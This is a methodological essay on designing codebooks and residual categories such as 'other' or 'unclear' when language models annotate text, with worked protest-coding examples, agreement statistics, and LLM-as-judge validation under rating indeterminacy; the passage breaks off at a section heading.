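# Codebook design and residual categories when language models annotate text

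## Coding text with a codebook, and why some items cannot be coded

Content analysis is a research method for turning texts into data that a researcher can count. For example, a researcher might want to know how newspapers cover protests and have ten thousand articles to go through. They choose a question in advance, such as whether the protesters used violence, list the permitted answers, and have people read each article and record one of them. This produces a column of labels that the researcher can put in a table or a statistical model. Oehmer-Pedrazzi, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Standardisierte Inhaltsanalyse in der Kommunikationswissenschaft*, count content analysis among the most central methods of communication research. It is also used outside universities. Neuendorf (2002), in *The Content Analysis Guidebook*, mentions a law firm that hired a professor to analyze news coverage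 of its clients, as evidence for moving a trial to another city.

Language models now do much of this reading. A social scientist gives the model written rules and a newspaper article to code. An AI developer gives it similar rules and a chatbot reply to check for harm. In both cases, none of the permitted answers is right for some texts. The article may not describe how the protesters behaved, or it may be about a tax dispute. A human coder can complain about such a text, but a language model returns a string of characters, so someone has to decide beforehand what that string should be and how to handle it.

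### How content analysis works

The Content Analysis Guidebook Online's *Human Coding Sample Materials*, from the website that accompanies Neuendorf's textbook, repeats her definition of the method: "the systematic, objective, quantitative analysis of message characteristics". In practice it has a few fixed parts. An *item* is the piece of text that receives a label, which may be a sentence, an article or a chatbot reply. The *codebook* holds the definitions and rules for assigning labels. The *annotator* is whoever assigns them, a person or a language model. (Most textbook writers say "coder" and "unit" for annotator and item.)

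A usable codebook entry gives the category's name and definition, when it applies, the near misses that belong elsewhere, and an example or two. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) distinguishes judgments of kind, where the annotator decides which category a unit belongs to, from judgments of magnitude. Uncodable items cause trouble in both, but it is easiest to see in judgments of kind.

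The researcher usually starts by drafting the codebook and training the annotators on it. Two or more annotators then label the same sample of items independently, and the researcher checks how often they agree. Everyone discusses the items the annotators disagreed on, the researcher rewrites the unclear rules, and the annotators try again on fresh items. They label the rest only when agreement is good enough.

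Neuendorf insists that every annotator needs training. She argues that a scheme should be objective enough for people of quite different backgrounds to apply it the same way, but only after they have learned it.

Categories must be *exhaustive*, meaning that together they cover every item, and *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no item falls under two of them. Berg's *An Introduction to Content Analysis* starts from Holsti's broad 1968 definition of content analysis as any way of drawing inferences from messages by systematically and objectively identifying their characteristics. Berg requires criteria "sufficiently exhaustive to account for each variation of message content", and researchers must apply them consistently enough that others looking at the same messages would get comparable results.

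In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ties exclusivity to what he calls a semantic domain, so labels need to exclude one another only within the same domain. Blue, green and red exclude one another as colors, and masculine and feminine as genders, but a single quotation typically touches several domains. A report can therefore receive one label for violence and another for the size of the crowd. When annotators keep wanting to assign two labels to the same item, it is worth checking whether the list combines two questions.

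Exhaustiveness is easier to satisfy, because adding "other" makes any list of categories exhaustive, even a bad one. A *substantive category* names something that the study wants to measure. A *residual category* is any code for items that receive no substantive category, such as "other", "not applicable" or "cannot determine". Residual categories can end up holding most of the data. The tutorial *Inter-Coder Agreement* reproduces an example from Krippendorff's textbook in which two coders sort 86 cases into categories 0, 1 and 2. Categories 1 and 2 carry a meaning, and 0 is for cases where the coders did not know what to assign. Both coders put the same 80 cases under 0. The categories are exhaustive and mutually exclusive, but the study can draw findings from only the other six cases.

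Even a sensible codebook can leave many items uncoded, partly because the texts weren't written to answer the researcher's questions. A person filling in a survey responds to those questions directly. Content analysts, as Krippendorff points out in *Coding Verbal Data*, usually begin with text that its writers produced for their own purposes, such as a speech, a poem or a diary. A reporter covering a march, for example, has a deadline and a word limit, and may not mention whether a window was broken because they don't know a researcher will later look for it.

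### Five kinds of uncodable item

An *uncodable item* is one that does not receive exactly one substantive category when the codebook is applied correctly. Whether an item is uncodable therefore depends on the codebook, and changing a rule can make the same item codable.

As a test case, suppose the protest study's codebook has three substantive categories: *no violence*, *violence against property* and *violence against other people*. It defines violence as physical force that causes or is intended to cause harm. A report can be coded *no violence* only if it gives some account of how the protesters behaved. If a report describes both broken windows and stones thrown at police officers, the annotator must record the violence against people. These rules still leave at least five kinds of case unsettled.

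Some items cannot be coded because the text leaves out the relevant information. Suppose a reporter writes that two thousand people marched to the ministry to demand higher pensions and that the minister promised a reply within a month, but doesn't describe how the marchers behaved. Most readers will assume that they were peaceful, because a journalist would have mentioned a riot. That is a reasonable guess, though a weaker one for a four-line agency item than for a long feature. The researcher could make the item codable by writing the guess into the codebook ("if the report mentions no violence, record *no violence*"). The study would then measure whether newspapers report violence, which is worth measuring, but it could no longer support claims about what protesters do.

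**Inapplicable question.** The researcher gathered the articles by searching for the word "protest". The results included an article about a football club lodging a protest against a referee's decision and an announcement of a march planned for next Saturday. Neither describes any conduct at a protest, so the question about violence does not apply, and further facts would not help. The football article should never have been in the collection, but the announcement may belong there for another purpose, such as a study of how organizers advertise.

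Some items cannot be coded because the codebook lacks a category for them. Suppose a detailed report describes a man setting himself on fire outside parliament in protest. The act was violent, but it harmed no other person and no property. The annotator has all the relevant information, but none of the substantive categories fits. The researcher can leave one such item in ten thousand under "other", but with two hundred, the study needs a fourth substantive category.

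In a **tie**, the codebook supports two conflicting codes. Suppose demonstrators link arms and walk into a line of police officers until the line gives way and several officers fall. One annotator records violence against other people because the marchers used force and people fell. Another records *no violence* because the marchers struck nobody and wanted only to get past. Ties are easy to confuse with silence, and a fairly good test is whether a video of the event would help. If a reporter writes only that "clashes broke out", a video could show who hit whom, so the item is a case of silence. A video of the officers falling would not settle the annotators' disagreement, because the researcher still has to decide where pushing ends and violence begins.

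The first four kinds arise from how the text and the codebook fit together, while the fifth, **process failure**, comes from the systems around them. A paywall may cut an article off after three sentences. The language model may decline to label a report with a graphic description of an injury, produce a label that isn't in the codebook, or return output in a format that the researcher's software can't read. In all these cases nobody has yet applied the codebook to the full text, so nobody knows whether the item is codable. Truncation causes the most trouble because it can look as if the article omits the information. If the stone-throwing comes in the ninth paragraph and the annotator receives only the first three sentences, "not stated" is correct for the excerpt but wrong for the article.

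Many codebooks have one code for all of this, such as "other/unclear". Suppose that of 1,000 reports, 560 receive *no violence*, 240 receive one of the two violence categories, and 200 receive "other/unclear". The invented counts below show what such a code might contain.

| Kind | Reports | What would settle the item | Where the item belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 60 | Another source on the same event | In the total for claims about coverage; unknown for claims about conduct |
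| Inapplicable question | 30 | Nothing | Out of the total |
| Missing category | 10 | A new category | In the total, under the new category |
| Tie | 20 | A ruling by the researcher | In the total, on whichever side the ruling puts it |
| Process failure | 80 | The full text, or another run | Wherever the new label puts it |

With only the merged code, the researcher can compute the share of violent protests in two obvious ways. Keeping all the reports in the total gives 240 out of 1,000, or 24 percent. Dropping the "other/unclear" ones gives 240 out of 800, or 30 percent. If the researcher then sorts the 200 and reruns the 80 failures, 60 of the failures might turn out to describe violence, because long and graphic reports are the ones that get cut off or refused. In that case, between 300 and 320 of the 970 reports of actual protests describe violence against property or other people, or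 31 to 33 percent, depending on the ties. Among the 910 reports with any account of the protesters' conduct, the share is 33 to 35 percent, so both of the original figures are too low.

Most of the shift comes from the assumption about the failures, and a different assumption would change the result differently. A researcher can check the assumption by looking at the failures, but only with the five separate codes, because the single code doesn't list failures separately. The merged code also hides what needs fixing. If "other/unclear" doubles between March and April, protesters may have taken up a new tactic, in which case the codebook needs revising, or a newspaper may have changed its paywall.

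Not every study needs five residual codes. Each extra code adds a boundary on which annotators can disagree, and a project that collects its articles by hand may never see an inapplicable item. On the logic alone, I would defend only two requirements as a minimum. Process failures should be recorded separately because they are not judgments about the text, and items excluded from the total should be distinguishable from those included in it.

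### Two coding schemes in use

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had AI agents write finite element programs, which engineers use to calculate how structures and materials respond to loads. The agents could test their code before submitting it. In 249 runs, an agent submitted a program that failed an independent evaluation, and the researchers wanted to know what was wrong with the agent's own checks. Their codebook has six substantive categories, including tests that cover too few situations and tests that share an error with the program. It also has two residual codes. NV is for runs with no observable verification, and OTHER is for runs with an identifiable verification failure that fits none of the six categories.

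NV means that the question does not apply, since an agent that ran no checks cannot have run defective ones. OTHER means that the codebook lacks a fitting category. A run may therefore receive several of the six failure codes at once, but never NV together with any of them. The word "observable" ties NV to the recorded run, so the annotator need not guess whether the agent made checks that the record does not show.

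The study handles the remaining kinds differently. Each run can receive several codes, which removes the need to choose when two failures are both present, and 137 runs carry both of the two most common codes. This helps less with a tie, where either label is defensible but applying both is not. Before coding began, the researchers set aside 94 runs that had ended without a program to evaluate, nearly all because the agent had used up its token budget. The annotators were judge models, meaning language models that rate the output of another AI system. When one returned an invalid judgment, the software tried again, for up to three attempts. Each judge model also returned an uncertainty flag with its labels, so it could report doubt without using a label to do so.

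The final counts for NV and OTHER were both 0 of 249. One of the two software environments partly explains the zero for NV. This environment, which supplied 146 of the runs, accepted a program only after the agent had executed some code successfully, so a run with no checking at all was unlikely there. The other environment had no such requirement, so its zero is better evidence about how agents behave.

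The zero for OTHER is harder to interpret. During development, Hamdi and colleagues used OTHER to find gaps in the codebook. A judge model that chose it had to explain what the existing categories missed, and the researchers then went back to the run and revised the definitions. The zero could mean that these revisions worked, or that the judge models were stretching broad categories to cover cases that didn't fit. The two broadest codes covered 73.1 and 70.3 percent of the runs, which is consistent with the second explanation. People would have to read a sample of the coded runs to determine which explanation is right. The researchers read more than twenty runs to build the codebook, and they acknowledge that the judge models may still have misclassified some runs.

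*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) uses the opposite design, in which the absence of a code is itself a result. The study compared eight language models on passages from 668 interviews. The models had a code for relevant content that fit nowhere else, and they could return an empty list when no code applied. But they worked through passages in batches, and when a model skipped a passage in an otherwise valid response, the software recorded that passage as uncoded too. As Tamme and colleagues acknowledge, an empty list could therefore mean either that the model had considered the passage and found nothing to code, or that it had never produced an answer. Since their agreement measure treats two empty lists as a perfect match, two models that both skipped a passage would count as agreeing about it.

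Researchers can easily separate items that no code fits from items that got no answer if they plan for it before the run. The model has to write an explicit value such as "no code applies", and the software leaves a blank only when no answer arrived. If both cases are left blank, nobody can tell them apart afterward without the raw output.

### Measures of agreement and accuracy

*Reliability* is the degree to which independent annotators, or repeated runs of one model, give the same labels. *Validity* is the degree to which the labels measure what the study says they measure. Reliability does not guarantee validity. For example, two annotators who both assume an event was peaceful when the report mentions no violence will agree on the pension march, even though the report doesn't establish whether it was peaceful.

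The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, but it overstates reliability when one category dominates. If two people each record *no violence* for nine reports in ten, picking the reports at random, they will still agree on about 82 percent of them. Chance-corrected measures estimate how much agreement to expect from the overall frequency of each category, then report how far the annotators exceeded it. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two annotators, while *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number and allows missing data. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) describes as the result to expect when observers cannot tell the units apart or assign values at random. Hamdi and colleagues used a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, for their three judge models, and got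 values from .551 for tests with ineffective pass criteria to .880 for changes that the agent made after its last test.

Chance-corrected agreement can still mislead when the residual category is too large. Of the 86 cases in *Inter-Coder Agreement*, both coders put 80 under "did not know". If they used categories 1 and 2 for the other six, agreeing on three and disagreeing on three, alpha for all 86 cases would be about .74, which many researchers would accept for tentative conclusions. For the six cases that carry the study's findings, it would be about .06. The high figure reflects the coders' agreement on which cases they could not code, so a reader who takes it as a measure of agreement on categories 1 and 2 will be badly misled.

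A second family of measures compares a model's labels with *reference labels*, which usually come from people. Accuracy, the share of labels that match, has the same weakness as raw agreement. If 10 of 100 reports describe violence, a model that labels every report *no violence* is 90 percent accurate but identifies none of the violent ones. Researchers therefore look at each category separately. *Precision* is the share of the model's labels for a category that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the category's true cases that the model labels correctly. If the model marks 8 reports as violent and 6 of them are, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent, because it identified 6 of the 10 violent reports. *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67 percent, and it drops quickly if either is poor.

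All of these depend on the reference labels being right, and uncodable items put that in doubt. If the people who made the reference had to choose between "violent" and "peaceful", somebody picked one for the pension march. A model that correctly answers "not stated" for that report is then marked wrong.

### From trained annotators to language models

Researchers used computers to code text long before language models existed. The older programs counted words from lists that the researcher had compiled. Neuendorf pointed out in 2002 that this method lacks the training step that shows whether human annotators understand the scheme and can apply it reliably, so the researcher has to use other checks instead.

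*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) persuaded many social scientists to try language models. The researchers gave ChatGPT and paid online workers the same instructions for labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, stance, topic and framing. Measured against labels from trained research assistants, ChatGPT was more accurate than the online workers by about 25 percentage points on average. Its repeated runs also agreed with each other more than the research assistants did, and each label cost less than a third of a cent. The models of that time are obsolete and the result now matters mostly as history, but the scoring method is still instructive. The researchers measured accuracy only on texts where both research assistants agreed. This gives a trustworthy reference, but it leaves out many of the items on which two careful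 readers would disagree, where one would expect to find ties.

By November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues could leave the classification of all 249 runs to language models. Three judge models labeled each run, and a fourth decided the 145 cases in which the first three produced different label sets. People had written the codebook and read some of the runs, but they did not label the full set.

A language model gets no training session, and it seldom flags an awkward item unless the researcher has given it a way to do so. When a team of human coders comes across an article announcing next Saturday's march, someone asks the researcher how to code it. The researcher tells them to leave such announcements out and adds the rule to the codebook, and everyone handles the next one the same way. A model given the same article and no rule for it returns a label that looks like all the others in the file,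 so the researcher doesn't learn that the codebook needed a rule.

Human annotators also learn unwritten rules during training, for example when a colleague laughs at the idea of counting the football club. They often live in the same country as the researcher and have similar newspaper-reading habits, so they fill gaps in the codebook as the researcher would. A model fills those gaps from what it absorbed in its own training, which may or may not lead to the same choices. Anything the researcher wants applied therefore has to be in the text the model receives.

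Models also make different kinds of errors from human annotators. People get tired, and their sense of a category shifts over weeks of work, but they also notice when odd articles keep turning up and mention it. A model usually codes each item or batch with no memory of the last, so it neither drifts in that way nor learns as it goes. If it reads the rules to mean that a report that doesn't mention violence should be coded *no violence*, it will probably code most such reports that way, and running it again won't reveal a consistent mistake. Five human annotators might have disagreed about those reports and so drawn attention to the problem.

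Researchers can reproduce some of what the training session did. Hamdi and colleagues ran two judge models on pilot cases and studied where they disagreed, which produced a list like the one a team meeting would. The requirement to explain every use of OTHER served the same purpose as a coder raising a question in training. Both methods work only when a model gives a different label from the others or marks a case as not fitting the categories. If two models confidently fill in the same missing information in the same way, the pilot produces no disagreement and no explanation. The researcher will discover the problem only if the pilot includes items deliberately chosen because their correct label is "not stated".

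## Choosing between a forced answer, an "unclear" option and several labels at once

Whoever writes a codebook has to decide what form an answer may take. The simplest form is *forced choice*, in which the annotator must pick exactly one of the listed options. The researcher can add a residual option such as "unclear" to the list, and choosing it instead of a substantive category is called *abstention*. The researcher can also ask the annotator to list every option they consider defensible for the item, and these options form the item's *response set*. Or the researcher can ask first whether the item is codable and then, if it is, which category fits.

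Two reports from the protest study show how these formats differ. The report on the pension march does not mention the marchers' conduct, while for the report on the police line, both *no violence* and *violence against other people* are defensible labels.

| Format | Pension march | Police line | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Probably *no violence* | Either label, depending on the annotator's leaning | Guesses look like any other label |
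| Forced choice plus "unclear" | "Unclear" | "Unclear", or either label | One code for different problems, and a way out of hard items |
| Response set | All three categories, or none, unless a rule settles it | Both labels | No single label to put in a table |
| Two questions in sequence | Stops at the first question | Passes the first question, then needs a ruling | Two judgments, so two chances for error |

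Forced choice gives every item a label, lets the standard statistics apply, and prevents annotators from skipping difficult texts. It works well when every item has one answer. It isn't necessary just because a label triggers an action. A filter must eventually block a chatbot's reply or let it through, but a developer can first record that the reply is borderline and then apply a rule such as "block the borderline ones", which is easy to change later.

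An "unclear" option is the easiest way to keep guesses out of the data. Whether it improves the data depends on who uses it and why. Survey researchers were studying that question long before anyone used language models to annotate text.

### The dispute over "don't know" in surveys

Survey interviewers usually leave "don't know" off the list of answers and record it only if the respondent volunteers it. Schuman and Presser, two survey methodologists, called this the standard question form. Researchers like it because it produces more substantive answers.

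Respondents may make some of those answers up. The political scientist Philip Converse distinguished people who admit that they have no opinion from people who feel obliged to produce one. The second group is hard to find, because an invented opinion looks the same in the data as a real one. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues looked for this group by asking about things that do not exist, so that any substantive answer had to be invented. They used response times to test whether people answer at random or try to work out what the unfamiliar name might mean and answer accordingly. They also examined whether fewer people invent an answer after reading that it is fine to have no opinion.

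If invented answers are the main problem, the researcher should offer "don't know". Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, used nine experiments from three household surveys to test the opposite worry, that the option invites people to *satisfice*, or do just enough to get past the question. The option most attracted the least educated respondents and those who put little effort into answering. People also chose it more often for questions late in the survey and when they could answer secretly instead of aloud.

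Leaving out the "no opinion" option did not make the answers worse. Krosnick and colleagues, who included Presser, judged quality by whether people answered consistently over time and whether their answers responded to a deliberate change in the question. If the extra answers had been random, both measures should have fallen. The researchers concluded that offering the option may not improve the data and may hide some opinions that people really hold.

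*Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) describes how this reading became conventional wisdom and argues that it should be reassessed. The evidence for it came from telephone and face-to-face interviews held around 1990. The article accepts that some respondents satisfice but disputes that this is the option's main effect.

People also choose "don't know" for different reasons. *Scale sensitive response behavior*, an article on survey scales, lists five that Krosnick and Fabrigar gave in 1997, apart from lack of knowledge. Respondents may have mixed feelings and find no middle category, hold a neutral view and find no neutral answer, not understand the question, be unsure what the points on the scale mean, or be satisficing.

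Most items on that list have a counterpart in text annotation. Mixed feelings with no middle category resemble a tie, and a neutral view with no neutral answer available is a case of a missing category. Confusion about the question or the scale points to a badly written rule.

The survey finding about omitting the option applies much less well to text annotation, because it depends on the possibility that the respondent has an opinion and will report it under mild pressure. The report on the pension march does not describe the marchers' conduct, and pressing the annotator for an answer cannot supply that information. The quality measures do not transfer either. A person who gives the same answer months apart probably has a view on the matter, but a model may give the same answer across repeated runs only because it repeats the same mistake.

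Models sometimes pick "unknown" when the text gives an answer. The wording of the option and the model's training are more plausible causes than the fatigue or boredom that can lead people to satisfice late in a survey. Whatever the cause, if abstentions cut a sample from 1,000 usable labels to 800, standard errors grow by about 12 percent, and the estimate is also biased if the lost items differ from the rest.

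The survey literature supports offering a residual option in text annotation more strongly than its best-known result suggests, because the annotator's task is to report what a text contains. It also gives a good reason to check who abstains and on what.

### How forced choice hides a tie

A residual option handles missing information fairly well, but ties are harder, and they are common in safety labeling. Developers usually validate a judge model by reducing people's ratings of chatbot outputs to one correct label per item, then comparing the model's ratings with those labels.

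Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this comparison can favor the wrong judge. They use *rating indeterminacy* to mean that more than one rating of an item can reasonably count as correct. This can happen because context is missing, the definition is vague, or people disagree about the property itself.

On their account, a rater first works out which options are defensible, and these form the response set. If the set contains two options and the format allows only one answer, the rater then has to choose between them. The researcher sees only the final choice. The rule behind it might be "when in doubt, call it toxic" or the reverse, and the rater may not be aware of having one. People and judge models can read an item the same way and still give different labels because they break ties differently.

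Suppose that of 100 chatbot outputs, 20 are clearly toxic, 50 are clearly not, and 30 could reasonably be labeled either way. People and a judge model agree on which group each output belongs to. When forced to choose, people call 10 of the 30 borderline outputs toxic, and the judge calls 20 of them toxic. People therefore report 30 toxic outputs in total, and the judge reports 40.

The two also appear to disagree about individual outputs. They match on all 70 clear ones. If their choices on the borderline ones are independent, the chance that both label an output "toxic" is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9, and the chance that both label it "not toxic" is also 2/9. They should then match on about 13 of the 30, for an overall agreement of about 83 percent and a Cohen's kappa of about .64. Without independence, agreement could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent with the same totals. A developer who saw these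 figures would probably conclude, wrongly, that the judge misreads some of the outputs.

A worse judge can score higher on the standard comparison. A second judge might call every borderline output "not toxic" and also miss a quarter of the clearly toxic ones (5 of 20). It would still agree with people on 85 percent of the outputs: 15 clearly toxic ones, all 50 harmless ones and the 20 borderline ones that people also called "not toxic".

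Collecting more forced-choice ratings does not solve this. The share of "toxic" answers is

share where only "toxic" is defensible + (share where both are defensible × probability of choosing "toxic" when both are).

For the people in the example, this is 0.20 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.30. But 30 clearly toxic outputs and no borderline ones would also give 0.30, as would 90 borderline outputs and no clearly toxic ones under the same one-third rule. The researcher knows only the 0.30, not the numbers that produced it, and a thousand more raters would only measure the 0.30 more precisely. Some researchers keep the distribution of human answers as a *soft label*, for example "30 percent toxic", instead of taking the majority. Guerdan and colleagues regard this as an improvement, but it leaves the same numbers unknown, since each rater still could not report the rest of their response set.

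Researchers can recover response sets from single answers only if each possible set has its own option. "Toxic" and "not toxic" form three sets that contain at least one label, so adding a third option meaning "both are defensible" is enough. Guerdan and colleagues call such a task *fully specified* and recommend designing tasks this way where possible. But three ordinary options already produce seven sets, and a five-point scale produces 31. That is too many to choose from, so for longer scales they recommend asking directly for the response set.

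How the extra option is defined matters as much as whether it is offered. If annotators use "maybe" both for borderline insults and for replies that make no sense without the earlier conversation, the researcher again cannot tell which kind of case a "maybe" refers to. The same problem can arise in safety datasets that put a middle level between "safe" and "unsafe". Survey researchers have long suspected that some respondents pick the middle of a scale to avoid admitting that they have no opinion.

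### Scoring response sets

Researchers can compare the response sets that people and judge models supply. For each option, Guerdan and colleagues take the difference between the share of human raters who included it and the share of the judge's runs that included it. They square the differences, add them over all the options, and average the totals over the items. The result is a form of mean squared error, and 0 is a perfect match.

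The first judge in the example scores 0, because it reads every output as people do. If the second judge also recognizes the 30 borderline outputs when asked for sets, it goes wrong only on the five toxic outputs it misses. On each of those, it leaves out "toxic", which everyone else included, and includes "not toxic", which nobody else did. Each contributes 2 to the total, so the second judge's average over 100 outputs is 0.10, and the better judge now ranks first.

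With response sets, the researcher still has to decide what counts as toxic, but can do so openly and after the labels are collected. In the example, 20 percent of outputs are toxic on the strict reading and 50 percent if every defensible case is included. The 30 percent from people and the 40 percent from the judge fall in between, and neither figure is based on a written rule.

Raters seldom all choose the same set of labels, so Guerdan and colleagues count an output as toxic if the share of raters who included "toxic" in their sets exceeds a threshold. If 40 percent of raters include "toxic" for a remark, the remark counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. A developer filtering replies for children might choose the lower threshold. A researcher reporting how often a chatbot is abusive could publish the result at several thresholds.

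A response set does not show why a rater chose more than one label. When a rater lists both "toxic" and "not toxic", the definition may be vague, or the rater may be missing the earlier messages that would show whether two friends were joking. To find out which, researchers need to ask for a reason as well. They also need to allow an empty set, because a rater who must list at least one label cannot report that none fits.

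### What the experiments found

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, factual consistency, relevance and fluency. For each of 200 items per task, they sampled each model ten times with forced-choice instructions and ten times with instructions to select every option that could reasonably apply.

The toxicity task used comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online discussion. The judges chose among "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", each with a short definition. The researchers chose comments on which the human raters had disagreed, so this task has far more ties than a typical sample of comments would. The human data also had one of the problems the study examines, because the researchers had to treat "no" and "unsure" as a single option when they reconstructed people's response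 sets.

The original raters had given only forced-choice answers on every task, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated their response sets. They used a parameter, β, for the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. If β is 0.3, for example, three in ten of the raters who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers varied the raters' β over the range of values they had measured for the judge models, and looked at which judge each agreement measure would select.

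β also shows how the correction works. In the example with 100 outputs, people label 70 "not toxic", of which 20 are borderline, so their β is 20/70, or about 0.29. The judge labels 60 "not toxic", of which 10 are borderline, so its β is about 0.17. The share of outputs for which "toxic" is defensible equals the measured share plus β times the rest. For people that is 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.70, and for the judge it is 0.40 + 0.17 × 0.60. Both come to about 0.50, and the apparent disagreement over how much toxicity there is disappears.

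The researchers then compared the selected judges on two practical jobs, filtering outputs and estimating how common a property is. In filtering, a good judge allows or suppresses the same outputs as people would. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen by response sets. In Guerdan and colleagues' illustrative comparison, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, but the standard method ranked it fourth. Such ranking changes were common across the tasks, and some were severe.

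The 31 percent figure is the worst case and depends on the simulated values of β, so it should not be read as the usual penalty for using forced choice. The researchers found that the judge models break ties differently from one another, but they did not measure how people break ties. Because the judges differ, at least some of them must break ties differently from people, which makes forced-choice agreement suspect as a way of comparing judges. The harm in a particular project depends on how many items are borderline. With few of them, the two methods will often choose the same judge.

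### Repairing data that already exist

Many projects have thousands of forced-choice ratings and no budget for new ones. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 paired ratings, in which the same rater gives both a single answer and a response set, are enough to reconstruct the sets reasonably well. The researcher estimates β from the pairs and applies it to the rest of the data.

A hundred pairs are more useful for choosing between judges than for estimating a rate. In the example, about 70 of the 100 would have "not toxic" as the single answer, and only those can be used to estimate β. Sampling error alone would then leave β uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction, and the corrected figure of 50 percent uncertain by about 7. The method also assumes that β is the same for every item within a task, which is doubtful if, say, raters who are unsure choose "not toxic"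 more often for sarcasm than for slurs.

Without paired ratings, a researcher can try a range of values for β and check whether the same judge ranks first each time. If it does, ties are unlikely to have determined the result. When neither approach is practical, Guerdan and colleagues suggest keeping the full distribution of answers and comparing people with judges by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This avoids some of the problems caused by reducing answers to a majority label, but β remains unknown.

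Response sets may be more work for people, but this is uncertain. With two or three options, answering "both" may be quicker than choosing one. Longer lists probably take more thought, and Guerdan and colleagues say the burden needs more research. They also found that hastily collected, noisy sets were still good enough for ranking judges, since the same human errors count against every judge. The ranking becomes less reliable if the errors favor how one judge interprets the items, and careless sets remain a poor basis for estimating how much toxicity there is.

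### Asking a model for several candidate labels

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, ask models for several labels for a different reason. Each item in their tasks has exactly one true label, but the model may not be able to identify it. A model that must give one label will sometimes be wrong, but if it can give two or three, the right one is more likely to be among them.

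One study compared three instructions. On TREC, a dataset of questions sorted into six types by what they ask about, the ordinary instruction was to assign one type. The second instruction added, "If you are unsure about your answer, please include other potential choices." The third asked for all possible choices from the start. GPT-3.5's answers included the true label more often with the third instruction than with the ordinary one on all three datasets in the comparison, by 14, 18 and 27 percentage points.

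Listing several labels guarantees some gain, because a model that listed every category would always include the right one. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured how far the list narrows the choice, as (*C* − *k*) / (*C* − 1) for *C* categories and *k* labels on the list. On a six-category task, one label scores 1, two score 0.8 and all six score 0. They then took the harmonic mean of this score and the share of lists that include the true label. They call the result F1, but it is not the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. For example, single labels that are right 70 percent of the time would score 0.82, and pairs that contain the right label 90 percent of the time would score 0.85. The lists from GPT-3.5 scored higher than its single labels on this measure too, so the model was not just listing everything.

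A table of results usually needs one label per item, so Xia and colleagues trained a smaller language model to choose from each item's list of candidates. At first, the smaller model treats all the candidates for an item as equally likely. As it learns from the easier items, its predictions shift the weight toward one candidate on each list. Training sets aside items for which the smaller model's best guess is not on the list, and brings them back only if the model becomes very confident in that guess.

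Across six classification tasks, the better of the two candidate instructions gave final labels 0.8 to 4.8 percentage points more accurate than those of a smaller model trained in the ordinary way on single labels. The largest gain was on TREC, from 76.0 to 80.9 percent. The advantage over the strongest competing method on each task was 0.3 to 2.6 points. These gains are useful but modest, and on several tasks the smaller model remained well behind one trained on human labels. On TREC's test questions, the best candidate method reached 87.8 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for training on human labels. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and a current model that gets more items right the first time has less to gain from a second guess.

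A list of two labels can mean different things. Xia and colleagues treat it as a model's uncertainty about which label is true, so picking the likelier one is an improvement. For Guerdan and colleagues, both labels can be correct, and picking one throws away that finding. The police-line report is a case of the second kind. A smaller model trained to choose between *no violence* and *violence against other people* would choose by whatever pattern it had learned from other reports, and the tie would again be broken by a rule the researcher can't see.

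The wording of the request should therefore match the purpose. "Include other labels if you are unsure" is about the model's confidence, while "select every label that the codebook supports" is about the item. A model may not separate the two reliably, so it is worth having people read a sample of its two-label answers before treating them as ties. Neither instruction allows an empty list, so a report on a football club's protest against a referee would still receive at least one label about violence.

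### Asking two questions in sequence

The football report is easier to handle if the annotator first answers a separate question. In the protest study, that question could be "Does this report describe how people behaved at a protest that took place?" The annotator then answers the question about violence only for reports that pass. The file shows whether the annotator found anything to code in each report, and the researcher can test that judgment separately. If the annotator also gives a reason for each "no", such as "no protest" or "conduct not described", the researcher knows which reports to leave out of the total.

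Mistakes at the first step can remove relevant items, and the final percentages won't show that they are missing. Suppose 800 reports describe the protesters' conduct and 200 of those, or 25 percent, describe violence. If the annotator wrongly rejects 40 of the 800 at random, the share stays at about 25 percent. If all 40 describe violence, perhaps because the violence comes late in a long article, the share drops to 160 out of 760, or 21 percent. Someone should therefore read a sample of the rejected reports as well as the accepted ones.

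A first question also does little about ties. The police-line report describes the marchers' conduct in detail, so it passes the first question, and an annotator notices the tie only when trying to choose a category. The second question can handle ties by accepting more than one label, or by offering a "both defensible" option whose definition excludes missing information. Together, the two questions distinguish ties, missing information and questions that don't apply, without a long list of codes on either question.

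Asking a language model the two questions in separate calls is safer. If it answers both at once, its choice of a violence label can lead it to mark the report as codable. If 800 of 1,000 reports are judged codable, separate calls bring the total to 1,800 instead of 1,000. A researcher who cannot afford this for the whole collection can use separate calls on a sample to estimate how many of the single labels in the rest are likely to be guesses or choices between labels that fit equally well.

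## Writing the rules for the residual category

The residual code needs a codebook entry whichever answer format a researcher chooses. This entry is often the shortest in the codebook, such as "Other: anything that does not fit the categories above". That wording makes the list of categories exhaustive but gives an annotator very little guidance.

### Why exclusion is not enough

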